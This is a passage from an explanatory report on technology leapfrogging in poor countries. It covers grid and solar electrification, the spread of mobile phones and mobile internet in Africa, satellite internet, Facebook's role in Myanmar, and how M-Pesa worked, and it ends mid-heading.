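People also need ways to use the power. When the United States began its rural programme in 1935, income per person was about eight times as high as in Kenya or India when their programmes began, and farmers could borrow to buy appliances. In India, electrification created more jobs outside farming in villages that were also benefiting from a boom in the price of guar, a local crop. In Kenya, households willing to pay at least $171 for a connection came to own 83 percent more types of appliance after connecting, while those who would connect only for less showed no clear increase. The Kenyan comparison covers few households, but it fits the evidence from the other countries that electricity is worth more where people have money, credit and customers.

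### Can solar power replace the grid?

Many people expect poor countries to skip the grid as they skipped landlines, because a household with a solar panel and a battery needs no power line and its supply does not depend on whether the neighbours pay their bills. Catherine Wolfram, one of the economists who ran the Kenyan experiment, disagrees. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a research institute, summarised her objections in *All Technology Leapfrogging Is Not the Same* (2014) as cost, the benefits of a central network, actual development goals and quality.

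Wolfram's *Three Reasons Why 'Real' Electricity Still Comes From the Grid* draws on a survey of more than 2,500 households in western Kenya about a decade ago. Home solar systems had cost their owners an average of $235, and a typical one had an 8-watt panel, two bulbs, a torch, a radio and a phone charger. Even an efficient small television needs about 15 watts, and an iron, which many families wanted, needs at least 1,000. The grid can run irons cheaply because households share its capacity and use their irons at different times. Households with solar still spent $3.41 a month on kerosene, compared with $3.90 for households with no electricity. Wolfram also argued that a developing country needs power for factories, offices and public transport, which home systems cannot supply. A mobile phone, by contrast, can replace a landline because it does most of what a landline does and is also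 portable.

The objection about cost has weakened most since then. The costs of renewable energy and batteries "have fallen dramatically", according to ENERGIA's *Tracking SDG 7* (2026), a summary of the latest international progress report. The Kenyan experiment also offers some support for solar, because the new grid customers used only about 360 watt-hours a day. A 100-watt panel would supply that much with five hours of full sun, even if a quarter of the energy were lost in storage. It would not replace the grid for a family that wanted to do more, since running a 1,000-watt iron for 15 minutes would use about two-thirds of the day's energy. But for a remote home with modest needs, a solar system could make more sense than a grid connection costing $739 or more.

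Wolfram's point about quality also depends on the grid working. Solar power may be a better choice than a grid connection that fails every evening. Burgess and colleagues say that solar panels and diesel generators compete with the grid only because its service is so poor.

Solar has not replaced the grid so far. The World Bank reports that off-grid solar and mini-grids (small local networks with their own generators) already serve hundreds of millions of people. But grid extensions and mini-grids provided almost 90 percent of new connections in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) data in Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*. Systems for single homes provided the rest.

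The case for leapfrogging is better for solar and wind farms that feed the grid. Energy for Growth Hub's *Assessing potential energy leapfrogs* (2024) uses three tests: whether a new technology has proved itself in mature markets, avoids the need for older infrastructure, and works at least as well as what it replaces. Mobile phones pass all three, and so do large solar and wind farms as sources of cheap bulk power. A country that builds these farms can skip many fossil-fuel power stations, but it still needs wires to carry the electricity and customers who pay for it.

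### Access today and Mission 300

In 2024, 92 percent of the world's people had electricity and 655 million did not, according to the World Bank (2026) and its partner agencies. The IEA's separate count is 730 million, according to pv magazine's *Slow progress on access to electricity in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025). In both counts, most of these people live in sub-Saharan Africa. Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010, according to SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*, but its population has grown almost as fast as its grid. Africa Sustainability Matters' *Sub-Saharan Africa now accounts for 86% of Global electricity access deficit* reports that 565 million people in the region had no power in 2010 and 563 million had none in 2024. In the region's rural areas, the number without power rose from 376 million to 447 million.

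In these figures, a household has access if it can draw 3 watts for four hours a day, according to SEforALL's *Tracking SDG7* (2026). That is enough for a light and a phone charger. By this measure, 83 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa's towns and cities have access, compared with 33 percent in the countryside.

Data on reliability are scarcer and older. Using figures from the 2010s, Burgess and colleagues estimate that firms lost 8.7 percent of output to power cuts in low-income countries and 1.6 percent in high-income ones. In Nigeria, nearly 60 percent of people had a connection in 2016, but the grid failed so often that most relied on small diesel generators.

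Mission 300, a programme led by the World Bank and the African Development Bank, aims to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030. According to SEforALL, it connected just over 50 million in the three years to July 2026, nearly twice the earlier rate. To reach its target, it must connect about 250 million more in four and a half years, which means going from about 17 million a year to about 55 million. Funding construction will not be enough if utilities still lose money on the people they connect.

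## Mobile phones: why they skipped the landline

Mobile phones took an average of 14 years to reach a country, compared with 51 for landlines. *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (Aker and Mbiti, 2010) reports that Africa had about 8.2 million landlines in 1998 and added only 2.4 million in the next ten years. Mobile subscriptions there rose from 16 million in 2000 to 376 million in 2008. Electricity utilities often lose money on each new customer, but phone companies found ways to profit from very poor customers, which gave them a reason to keep expanding.

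### One tower, thousands of customers

A landline network needs wires along the roads and into each home. Like the electricity grid, it costs the most per customer where people live far apart. A mobile tower in Africa typically serves everyone within 5 to 10 kilometres, an area of about 80 to 310 square kilometres. At 50 people per square kilometre, that area holds 4,000 to 16,000 people, and the company doesn't have to lay a wire when one of them buys a phone.

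Companies were still more likely to build towers where people were richer and lived closer together, and less likely to build them on high or steep land or far from main roads. Power lines followed similar patterns, but mobile coverage spread much faster. The share of Africans living within range of a signal rose from about 10 percent in 1999 to more than 60 percent in 2008.

### Selling to people with little money

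Prepaid credit removed the need for bills and credit checks. A customer buys a small amount of credit from a shop or street seller and can't make calls once it runs out, so nobody can run up a debt. Electricity utilities like Bihar's supply power before customers pay, and often go unpaid. Mo Ibrahim, the Sudanese founder of the phone company Celtel, thought mobile phones could not have worked in Africa without prepaid credit "because it's a cash society".

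In most African countries the caller pays for the whole call, so receiving one is free. (Mobile customers in the United States long paid for incoming calls too.) A poor family could keep almost no credit on its phone and still hear from a relative in the city. People could also ask someone to call back, for free, by ringing and hanging up before they answered. The phone company still earned some money from these customers, because a caller's network pays a fee to the network that receives the call.

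The handset was a large expense. In about 2009, the cheapest one in Kenya cost half the average monthly income. In Niger it cost as much as 12.5 kilograms of millet, enough to feed a family of five for about five days. Many people therefore shared phones. In Kenya, 47 percent of people owned a phone in 2009, but 80 percent had access to one.

Kenya's mobile coverage hardly changed between 2006 and 2009, yet subscriptions tripled to 17 million. Aker and Mbiti attribute the growing number of poor, elderly and rural phone owners partly to cheaper handsets and prepaid credit sold in smaller amounts.

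### Working around a weak grid

When 60 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile signal, barely a quarter had electricity. Phone companies powered most of their towers with diesel generators and could spread the cost of fuel over thousands of customers. The phones needed very little power, and people could take them to a shop to be charged from a car battery or small generator. A household could therefore use a phone for years before getting electricity.

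### Competition and monopoly

Kenyan firms surveyed in 2003 waited an average of 100 days for a landline, and most paid a bribe to get one. The average bribe was $117, in a country where GDP per person was $780. Firms also reported an average of 36 days a year with interrupted service. By then, between 83 and 93 percent of firms in the Kenyan, Tanzanian and Ugandan surveys used mobile phones.

Nigeria had about 400,000 working phone lines for 120 million people in 2000, according to Techpoint Africa's *The auction that changed everything*. The government auctioned mobile licences in January 2001, and subscriptions rose from 270,000 that year to 185 million in 2019, Techpoint Africa reports. The state-owned phone company, Nitel, also ran a mobile service, but its connections peaked at around 1 million and then fell. GSMA Intelligence's *Nigerian operators face revenue pressure in crowded marketplace*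 lists strikes, vandalism, a lack of investment and allegations of corruption among Nitel's problems. Private companies succeeded in the same country with similar technology, so technology alone cannot explain their growth.

The Nigerian figures below come from Techpoint Africa and TechAfrica News (2026). The Kenyan figures come from Aker and Mbiti, IndexMundi's *Ethiopia vs. Kenya* and BitcoinKE's *Ethiopia Now Accounts for Over 27% of Mobile Subscriptions* (2025). The Ethiopian figures come from IndexMundi and the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Ethiopia*.

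| Country | Landlines per 100 people | Mobile subscriptions per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.3 (2000) | 0.2 (2001), 84 (January 2026) |
| Kenya | 0.1 (2019) | about 40 (2009), 104 (2019), 126 (2024) |
| Ethiopia | 1.0 (2019) | 0 (1995), 5 (2009), 36 (2019), 65 (2024) |

The latest Nigerian figure covers all active telephone lines, but almost all of them are mobile. Subscriptions can exceed 100 per 100 people because many people have several SIM cards, so these figures do not measure how many people own a phone.

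According to GSMA (2024), the mobile industry's association, Ethiopia kept its state telecoms monopoly until 2021, when it licensed a second company, Safaricom Ethiopia. In 2019, Ethiopia had more than 15 times as many landlines as Kenya but only about a third as many mobile subscriptions per person. Adjovi (2019), in *The liberalisation of the telecoms market in Ethiopia presents a new opportunity*, blames the monopoly for holding the market back.

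Ethiopia is also poorer than Kenya, landlocked and mainly rural, so monopoly may explain only part of the gap. Mali, also poor and landlocked, is a closer comparison. In 2022 it had 112 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Mali*, while Ethiopia had 57.

Ethiopia's figures are uncertain too. The World Bank now gives 36 mobile subscriptions per 100 people for 2017, but the *Measuring the Information Society Report 2018*, from the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), gave 60. Even the higher figure was below the African average of 74.

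Subscriptions in Ethiopia have grown quickly since 2020, but the former monopoly, Ethio Telecom, still had 94 percent of the market in 2024, according to Connecting Africa's *Ethiopia's telecoms liberalization makes progress*. Most of the growth therefore came from Ethio Telecom. The prospect of a rival may have made it try harder, though the subscription figures alone are not enough to show that.

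### What phones did for fishermen, traders and farmers

In the 1990s, fishermen in northern Kerala, in southern India, sold sardines at beach markets about 15 kilometres apart. They could usually visit only one market a day, and could not check prices from the sea or store fish overnight. One morning in January 1997, 11 fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch. Meanwhile, 27 buyers at two markets within 15 kilometres were about to leave without fish.

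For *The Digital Provide* (2007), Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units from 15 of these markets every week between 1996 and 2001. During that time, mobile service reached three stretches of the coast on different dates. Fishermen with phones began calling buyers in several markets and agreeing on a price before they landed.

| Outcome in Kerala | Before phones | After phones |
|---|---|---|
| Fishermen selling outside their local area | 0% | 30–40% |
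| Variation in price between markets (standard deviation as a share of the average) | 60–70% | 15% or less |
| Fishermen unable to sell their catch | 5–8% | 0% |

Fishermen's profits rose by an average of 8 percent, and the price consumers paid fell by 4 percent. In each of the three areas, the change came soon after phone service began, while areas still without phones saw little change. A general improvement in boats, roads or government policy would be unlikely to produce that pattern three times.

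The effects in Niger were smaller. *Information from markets near and far* (Aker 2010) estimated that mobile service reduced differences in grain prices between markets by 10 to 16 percent. The reduction was larger between markets with higher transport costs. Grain traders with phone service checked prices in more markets and sold in more of them, and Aker had earlier found that their profits rose by 29 percent a year.

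Farmers in Niger gained less. In *Mobile Phone Coverage and Producer Markets*, Aker and Fafchamps found that phone coverage reduced differences between markets in the prices farmers received by 6 percent for cowpeas, which insects often destroy in storage, but had no effect for millet or sorghum, which keep better. It did not raise the average price farmers received for any of these crops. In 2006, about 30 percent of traders had a phone that they used for business, compared with less than 5 percent of farm households, so traders probably kept most of the savings from cheaper information.

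Jensen's findings encouraged organisations around the world to set up services that send farmers market prices. *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (Fafchamps and Minten, 2012) tested one of them in a randomised experiment in 100 villages in Maharashtra, in western India. The service, Reuters Market Light, texted farmers prices, weather forecasts and crop advice for about $1.50 a month, according to J-PAL's *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*. Farmers said the messages had influenced some of their decisions. The service had small effects on where they sold and how they graded their crops, but no statistically significant effect on the average price they received.

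### Why the results differ

Jensen and Aker measured the effect of phones arriving where people had few other ways to learn distant prices. Fafchamps and Minten measured the effect of adding a text service for farmers who already had phones and could call a trader or a neighbour, so their result is weak evidence about the value of phones themselves. Phone calls also let fishermen find a buyer and negotiate a sale, which they could not do by receiving a text message.

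Information is also worth more when goods spoil quickly. A fisherman who chose the wrong beach could lose the day's catch, while a farmer with a sack of millet could wait for a better price. The results for cowpeas and millet in Niger fit this explanation.

Sellers must also be able to act on what they learn. The Kerala fishermen could reach another market with about 205 rupees of fuel, or less than $6. On that January morning, the trip could have earned a boat at Badagara as much as 3,400 rupees more. Mbiti told SMU, a university in Texas, that knowing the price of beans does not help a farmer who has no road to the market.

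Debt can also limit sellers' choices, because in some fishing communities people who borrow from a buyer must sell their catch to that buyer. Srinivasan and Burrell interviewed people in northern Kerala's fishing industry in 2012 and found that fishermen there were unusually free to choose their market (*On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, 2015). Cooperatives and government-run societies had helped loosen buyers' control, and the coastline made it practical to land in different places. Srinivasan and Burrell accepted Jensen's main result but doubted it would hold everywhere.

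Steyn (2016), in *A Critique of the Claims About Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman*, goes further and rejects Jensen's method. Steyn objects, among other things, that Jensen compared markets using prices from 7:30 to 8:00 a.m., although Steyn found some still selling at 11:00. But Steyn visited in 2014, 13 years after Jensen's survey ended, and Jensen reports similar results for other times of the morning. Steyn is more persuasive in arguing that evidence from one stretch of coast cannot establish what phones do for farmers across the developing world.

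### Was the phone an exception?

NextBillion's *The Limits of Leapfrogging* (2008) reprints an article in which *The Economist* argued that few technologies could repeat the mobile phone's success. Mobile phones use radio instead of wires, their towers can run on generators, and people don't need to read to make a call. Most other technologies depend more on older ones. For example, a project to connect every hospital in Ethiopia to the internet ended when it became clear that the hospitals had more serious problems.

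*The Economist* cited World Bank research on how often new technologies that had reached 5 percent of their potential market went on to pass 50 percent. In rich countries 23 out of 28 did, compared with only 6 out of 67 in developing countries. The World Bank concluded that countries need basic infrastructure to absorb new technologies.

That comparison may exaggerate how often technologies stall, because some of the 67 could still have been spreading. In 2008, sub-Saharan Africa had about one mobile subscription for every three people, so mobile phones would not yet have passed the 50 percent mark there.

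The phone's success depended on how companies sold it and governments regulated it, as well as on its design. Ethiopia could buy the same towers and handsets as its neighbours, but remained far behind them under a monopoly. Companies and governments can also apply prepaid credit and competition to other products.

Phones also made further leapfrogging easier. Digital Planet gives the example of mobile money, which spread in a region with only about five bank branches per 100,000 people. Its other example, solar power for homes, is less convincing because small systems cannot do most of what a working grid can. *The Economist* was right that most technologies need older infrastructure, but phones that people already own provide much of it for the services that run on them.

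### A checklist for other technologies

Phones had many advantages at once, and these studies do not measure how much each contributed to their speed. Together they suggest that a technology will spread quickly in poor countries if:

- one installation can serve thousands of people, and adding another customer costs little;
- customers can pay in advance, in cash and in small amounts;
- people can share the equipment, and still benefit when they have almost no money to spend;
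- suppliers can profit from poor customers, and new competitors can enter the market;
- it works where electricity, roads and wired networks are poor;
- people can use it without much training or the ability to read;
- it quickly saves them money or time, for example by replacing a long trip with a call.

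## The internet: coverage without use

Mobile internet uses the same towers as phone calls, so companies could often extend it by adding equipment to existing towers. Mobile broadband now covers 92 percent of Africans, but only 28 percent use mobile internet on their own device, according to GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026). The internet lacks some of the advantages that helped basic phones spread, because it usually requires a more expensive phone, some ability to read, and content in a language the user knows.

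### Who has a signal and who is online

Of the 3.4 billion people worldwide who do not use mobile internet, 3.1 billion have a signal available (GSMA, 2026). This group is called the usage gap. The other 300 million or so have no signal and make up the coverage gap. Some 160 million people came online in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. At the 2025 rate, connecting the remaining 3.4 billion would take about 21 years, even if the population stopped growing.

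The share of Africans without mobile internet coverage fell from 41 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Over the same period, the usage gap, or the share who have coverage but don't use mobile internet, grew by nearly 20 percentage points to 64 percent. These figures imply that the share using mobile internet rose only from about 15 to 27 percent. The usage gap can therefore grow even as more people get online, because newly covered people count toward it until they start using mobile internet.

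*The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (Shanahan and Bahia, 2025) reports a coverage gap of 10 percent in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024. TechAfrica News (2026) reports a usage gap of 63 percent, which it describes as a share of people with a signal. GSMA usually measures the usage gap as a share of the whole population, which makes the problem look smaller. For Africa as a whole, a usage gap of 64 percent of the population means that 70 percent of people with a signal do not use mobile internet.

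ITU counts internet users on any device, including a borrowed phone or a computer at work, so its totals are higher. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, are online in 2026. The table compares the richest and poorest countries using figures from the same release.

| Measure in 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% |
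| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | More than 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G signal | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

*Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (Odendaal, 2026) reports that ITU's previous edition put internet use in low-income countries at 23 percent. A rise of nine percentage points in a year would be extraordinary. ITU revises its earlier estimates with each edition, and countries move between income groups, so the two figures do not show a trend.

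Faster networks still don't reach many people in low-income countries, where 4G covered 52 percent of the population in 2024, according to ITU's *More than half of the world's population now covered by 5G* (2024). Only 32 percent use the internet at all, so WIPO's high estimates for 4G, which are based on coverage, are a poor measure of use.

### Women are less likely to be online

In low- and middle-income countries, 65 percent of women and 74 percent of men use mobile internet, according to TelecomLead's *1.5 bn Women Use Mobile Internet, But 810 mn Remain Offline*. This is a gender gap of 12 percent by GSMA's measure, which divides the difference by men's use.

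In sub-Saharan Africa, women's use is 26 percent lower than men's. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) puts women's use there at 35 percent, which implies about 47 percent for men. Women's use has risen from 23 percent in 2017, but the number of women offline still rose from 211 million to 226 million because the population grew. ITWeb's *Smartphone gap keeps African women offline* (2026) puts the gap at 34 percent in rural areas and 21 percent in towns and cities.

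South Asia has changed much faster. Between 2017 and 2025, the share of women there using mobile internet rose from 17 to 51 percent, and the gender gap fell from 66 to 25 percent. Most of the region's people live in India, where Reliance Jio began selling very cheap 4G data in 2016 and forced its rivals to cut their prices. Lower prices probably explain part of the rise, and its speed suggests that a large usage gap need not last for decades.

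### Owning a phone and owning a smartphone

Eighty-four percent of adults in developing countries own a mobile phone, but only about two-thirds own a smartphone, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone ownership is widespread. Why is digital inclusion still lagging?* The other phone owners have basic phones without a browser. Smartphone ownership is about 80 percent in East Asia and the Pacific, 40 percent in South Asia and 33 percent in sub-Saharan Africa.

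The difference is especially large for women in sub-Saharan Africa, of whom 72 percent own a phone but only 34 percent own a smartphone. Almost the same share use mobile internet. An AI app can reach the women who own smartphones, but a service has to work by voice call or text message to reach the other phone owners on their own phones.

According to Semafor's *Basic mobile phone costs hold back Africa's connectivity, report says*, 60 percent of Africa's mobile internet subscribers use older 3G smartphones or feature phones, which are simpler handsets with limited internet functions. Counting these people as connected hides how much less they can do online than other subscribers.

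### What keeps people offline

In GSMA's surveys, the price of a handset is the biggest barrier, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, an entry-level internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 percent of their average monthly income. In sub-Saharan Africa, it cost the poorest fifth 76 percent, down from 87 percent in an earlier edition of the survey, according to Semafor.

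That improvement may already have ended. Memory chip prices more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026, then rose another 80 to 90 percent in three months. GSMA blames demand from AI data centres, so building AI systems is raising the price of the phones that poor people would need to use them. In March 2026, TechAfrica News reported on plans to pilot $40 smartphones in six African countries. By September, GSMA considered its target prices of $20 and $30 out of reach. It had estimated that almost 1.6 billion people in the usage gap could afford a $30 phone.

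Price is probably not the whole explanation. Basic phones spread in Kenya when even the cheapest cost half a month's average income, while an entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa cost about 26 percent of monthly GDP per person in 2024, according to TelecomLead. The measures differ, but the comparison suggests that many people do not yet expect a smartphone to be useful enough to justify its price. A basic phone was immediately useful to someone who wanted to call a relative, but the internet is less useful to people who cannot read what they find there.

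Giving phones away does not necessarily solve the problem either. The World Bank reports that in studies in Tanzania and Malawi, women who received free devices often sold them or lost control of them to a relative. Some people also lack the identity documents they need to register a SIM card.

Data is another expense. ITU's standard basket is the cheapest mobile plan with a minimum amount of data, which ITU (2025) set at 2 GB a month. The usual target is for it to cost 2 percent of average income. In 2026 it costs 1.2 percent in the median country worldwide and 6.1 percent in the median least developed country. The least developed countries are a United Nations category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group.

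The average subscriber in a low-income country uses more than 2 GB. In nine out of ten of these countries, 5 GB costs more than 10 percent of average monthly income, according to TechAfrica News (2025), and about 20 percent of monthly income for the poorest 40 percent of people. Free Wi-Fi in places such as libraries and cafés has done little to help, since only about 5 percent of adults in developing economies use it.

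Low literacy limits what people can do online, even when phones and data are cheap. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, estimates that about a third of adults in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and write. Voice messages and video help, but most apps still require people to read menus and warnings and type passwords.

People who can read may find little online in their own language. W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, estimates that about half of all sites are in English, while Swahili and Hausa, which both have tens of millions of speakers, each account for less than 0.1 percent. This count gives a tiny site the same weight as a huge one and leaves out conversations on WhatsApp, so it exaggerates the shortage of things to read. It is a better guide to the shortage of formal information, such as health advice. AI translation could reduce this shortage, although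 its quality varies greatly between languages.

### Fast internet and African jobs

People who never go online can still benefit if the internet helps local firms grow and hire. Hjort and Poulsen (2019) looked for this effect in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, which studies the new submarine cables from Europe that reached the African coast in the late 2000s and early 2010s. They made connections much faster, but only in places linked to the main cables on land.

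The economists compared people living within about 500 metres of a main land cable with people living somewhat farther away, before and after a submarine cable reached their country. A national boom or change of government should affect both groups, so it would not explain a difference that appeared between them just as the fast connection arrived. The data came from three sets of surveys covering 12 countries.

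After fast internet arrived, the chance that a person near a cable had a job rose by 6.9 percent in the first set of surveys, 13.2 percent in the second and 3.1 percent in the third, which covered only South Africa. These are proportional increases, so if 60 percent of people had jobs beforehand, a 6.9 percent rise would bring the figure to about 64 percent. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, but less-educated people gained work too. Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that jobs had moved from unconnected areas. They also found that more firms opened in South Africa and that manufacturers in Ethiopia became more productive.

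The economist David Roodman re-examined the data in a comment on the paper (2024) and found that most of the results were fragile, changing when he located the survey sites differently or redrew the 500-metre zone, which has no clear technical basis. Most of the location data are also too imprecise for such a narrow zone. To protect privacy, for example, one survey shifts its published locations by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 kilometres in the countryside, so a household that seems to be beside a cable may be well outside the zone.

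Random errors in location usually hide a real effect instead of creating a false one, so Roodman's criticism does not show that the cables created no jobs. But it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The study also covers places near main cables, which tend to have more firms and better electricity than the villages where most offline people live.

### What satellites change

Satellites in low orbit can provide fast internet where there are no towers or cables. The American company SpaceX runs the largest such service, Starlink, and flies most of its satellites about 550 kilometres up. Older internet satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, which adds a delay of roughly half a second to every exchange. A Starlink customer needs a dish, a clear view of the sky and electricity.

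Starlink's equipment is expensive for a household. In Kenya in 2024, a standard kit cost about $350, roughly two months of average income, and monthly service cost about $10 for 50 GB or $50 for unlimited data. Starlink launched in Zimbabwe that year at the same kit price, with a standard plan at $50 a month. In October 2024, it announced that its monthly price in Nigeria would rise from 38,000 to 75,000 naira (about $23 to $46), and the regulator objected that it had not approved the increase. Starlink had about 65,000 subscribers in Nigeria at the time, in a country of more than 200 million people.

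A school, clinic or café can spread these costs over many users. Fifty people sharing a $50 plan would pay $1 each, but they would still need smartphones or computers. Power is another obstacle. A standard dish draws at least 50 watts, but the typical home solar system in Wolfram's Kenyan survey had an 8-watt panel.

Satellite internet also has limited capacity. Each satellite divides its bandwidth among the customers below it, so the service suits thinly populated areas better than cities. Starlink stopped accepting new customers in Nairobi in November 2024 because it had run out of capacity there, and resumed sales in 2025.

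Governments also decide whether people can buy Starlink. Nigeria and Kenya have had it since 2023. The Democratic Republic of the Congo banned it in March 2024, citing security, and licensed it in May 2025. In South Africa, it still had no licence at the end of 2025. The country's rules require telecoms companies to be 30 percent owned by people from groups disadvantaged under apartheid, and SpaceX would not sell a stake in its local business.

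Newer satellites can connect directly to some ordinary phones, without a dish. Airtel Africa, which runs mobile networks in 14 countries, announced in December 2025 that it would offer this through Starlink, beginning with text messages and data for selected apps. Such services could greatly help the roughly 300 million people in the coverage gap, but they do much less for the 3.1 billion who have a signal and do not use the internet, because they do not make smartphones cheaper or improve literacy.

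### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar went from almost no internet use to mass use within a few years. Under military rule, a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars or more. After the government let in two foreign phone companies in 2014, the price fell to about $1.50. Cheap smartphones arrived at the same time, and by 2018 about 18 million of the country's roughly 50 million people used Facebook. For many, it was their main source of news and effectively the whole internet.

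Adding these users cost Facebook very little, but checking what they posted required people who could read Burmese. In 2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking content reviewer, according to the Reuters investigation *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018). It had no staff in the country. Many phones encoded Burmese letters in a local system incompatible with the international standard, which made automatic detection harder. Facebook's translation tool turned one post calling for the killing of Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow.

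Outsiders noticed the danger early. Aela Callan, a filmmaker studying hate speech in Myanmar, met a senior Facebook executive in November 2013 to warn about attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In July 2014, a false rape accusation against a Muslim business owner spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In 2015, the technology entrepreneur David Madden told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the same role in Myanmar as radio had in Rwanda's genocide.

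None of these people could remove a post. Local organisations could report hate speech and wait for a reply. The government could block Facebook entirely, as it briefly did in Mandalay, but it had no good way to remove particular posts. Parts of the state were also spreading the propaganda. *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military* (Mozur 2018, *The New York Times*) reported that as many as 700 people had worked on a covert military operation that used fake accounts and pages about celebrities. Facebook could act against both the posts and the accounts, but had few people able to judge them.

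In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The following month, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and Muslims of an imminent Buddhist one. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later said the company's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves, and that their warnings had taken more than four days to reach the company.

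Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief and 19 other people and organisations on 27 August 2018, almost five years after Callan's meeting and a year after the mass expulsions began. The pages and accounts it removed that day had almost 12 million followers. By November, Facebook had 99 reviewers who could read Myanmar's languages. It also reported finding 63 percent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone complained, up from 13 percent in late 2017. That figure leaves out any hate speech that neither Facebook nor its users caught.

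A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published its detailed findings in September 2018. It called for Myanmar's top generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide, and described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred. It judged the company's response "slow and ineffective" and criticised it for failing to provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. The mission did not measure how much violence Facebook posts had caused, but recommended an independent investigation into this.

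Facebook commissioned BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to assess the company's impact in Myanmar. *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (BSR, 2018) concluded that before 2018 the company had done too little to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. BSR recommended stricter enforcement, more public data on Myanmar and preparation for the 2020 election. It also argued that Facebook could not solve the problem alone, because Myanmar had weak legal protections and many users there had little experience in judging what they saw online.

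Hatred of the Rohingya predates Facebook's spread in Myanmar. In 2012, when only about 1 percent of the country's people were online, serious violence broke out in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived. The army also planned and carried out the 2017 campaign, and might have done so without social media. The evidence that Facebook responded too slowly is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many lives a faster response would have saved.

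## Mobile money: how a service spread without banks

People can use mobile money without a bank account. It works by text message or a simple menu on basic phones, so they don't need a smartphone or an internet connection either. The phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in Kenya in March 2007. Four years later it had about 14 million accounts, enough for roughly 70 percent of the country's adults. Kenya's banks had only about 1,000 branches at the time.

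### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send 2,000 shillings (about $27 in 2010) to her mother, who lives 200 kilometres away. The fees below are from M-Pesa's early years, as reported in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014).

1. A shopkeeper in Nairobi has already become an M-Pesa agent by buying about $1,200 of electronic money from Safaricom. This stock is called the agent's float.
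2. The worker hands the agent 2,030 shillings in cash. The agent sends the same amount of electronic money from the float to the worker's account. Deposits are free.
3. The worker sends 2,000 shillings to her mother's phone number. Safaricom moves the money between their accounts, takes a fee of 30 shillings and notifies the mother by text message.
4. The mother goes to an agent near her home and sends the electronic money to that agent, who gives her cash. Withdrawing costs 1 to 2 percent, or 20 to 40 shillings.

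The whole transfer costs 50 to 70 shillings, some of which goes to the agents as commission. A one-way bus ticket to deliver the money in person would cost about 400 shillings.

No banknotes travel between the two towns, so the Nairobi agent ends up with more cash and less electronic money, and the village agent with the reverse. Both have to keep restoring the balance through their bank accounts. In a 2010 survey of nearly 7,700 agents, 31 percent ran out of electronic money at least once every two weeks, and 16 percent ran out of cash that often. A customer whose agent had run out could try another, if there was one nearby.

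Safaricom keeps the cash that backs customers' balances in trust accounts, which were at three commercial banks in this period. A trust is meant to keep customers' money separate from the company's own, but Jack and Suri describe these as ordinary current accounts with no restrictions on Safaricom's access. Customers therefore depended heavily on the company's honesty and the banks' soundness.

### Why it spread so fast in Kenya

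Many Kenyans work far from their families, and nearly half of the households in Jack and Suri's survey had sent money to someone in the previous six months. People used to carry the money themselves or give it to a friend or a bus driver, which was slow and exposed them to theft. For transfers that households received in 2008, M-Pesa fees averaged 51 shillings, compared with 145 for a bus driver or courier and 184 for the postal bank.

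M-Pesa began with a £1 million grant from the British government to Vodafone, Safaricom's part-owner, according to *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, 2019), a critique of M-Pesa's reputation. The plan was to provide small loans, but customers turned out to be more interested in sending money, a use Safaricom's designers had not foreseen.

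A payment service is useful only if the people its users want to pay can receive the money. Safaricom had 78 percent of Kenya's mobile customers in 2010, so most people's relatives were already on its network. It also had many potential agents, since many shopkeepers already sold its phones and prepaid credit. The number of agents grew from about 4,000 in late 2008 to 28,000 in April 2011, while banks added fewer than 200 branches between 2008 and 2010.

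Kenya had no law on electronic money in 2007. The central bank reviewed Safaricom's plans for M-Pesa and wrote that it had no objection to the launch. It capped transactions at 35,000 shillings ($470) and balances at 50,000 shillings ($670), which limited how much any one customer could lose. Late in 2008 the acting finance minister ordered an audit of M-Pesa, reportedly after lobbying by banks, and the auditors found the service sound. Parliament passed a law on payment systems in 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014.

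### Nigeria and Ghana took longer

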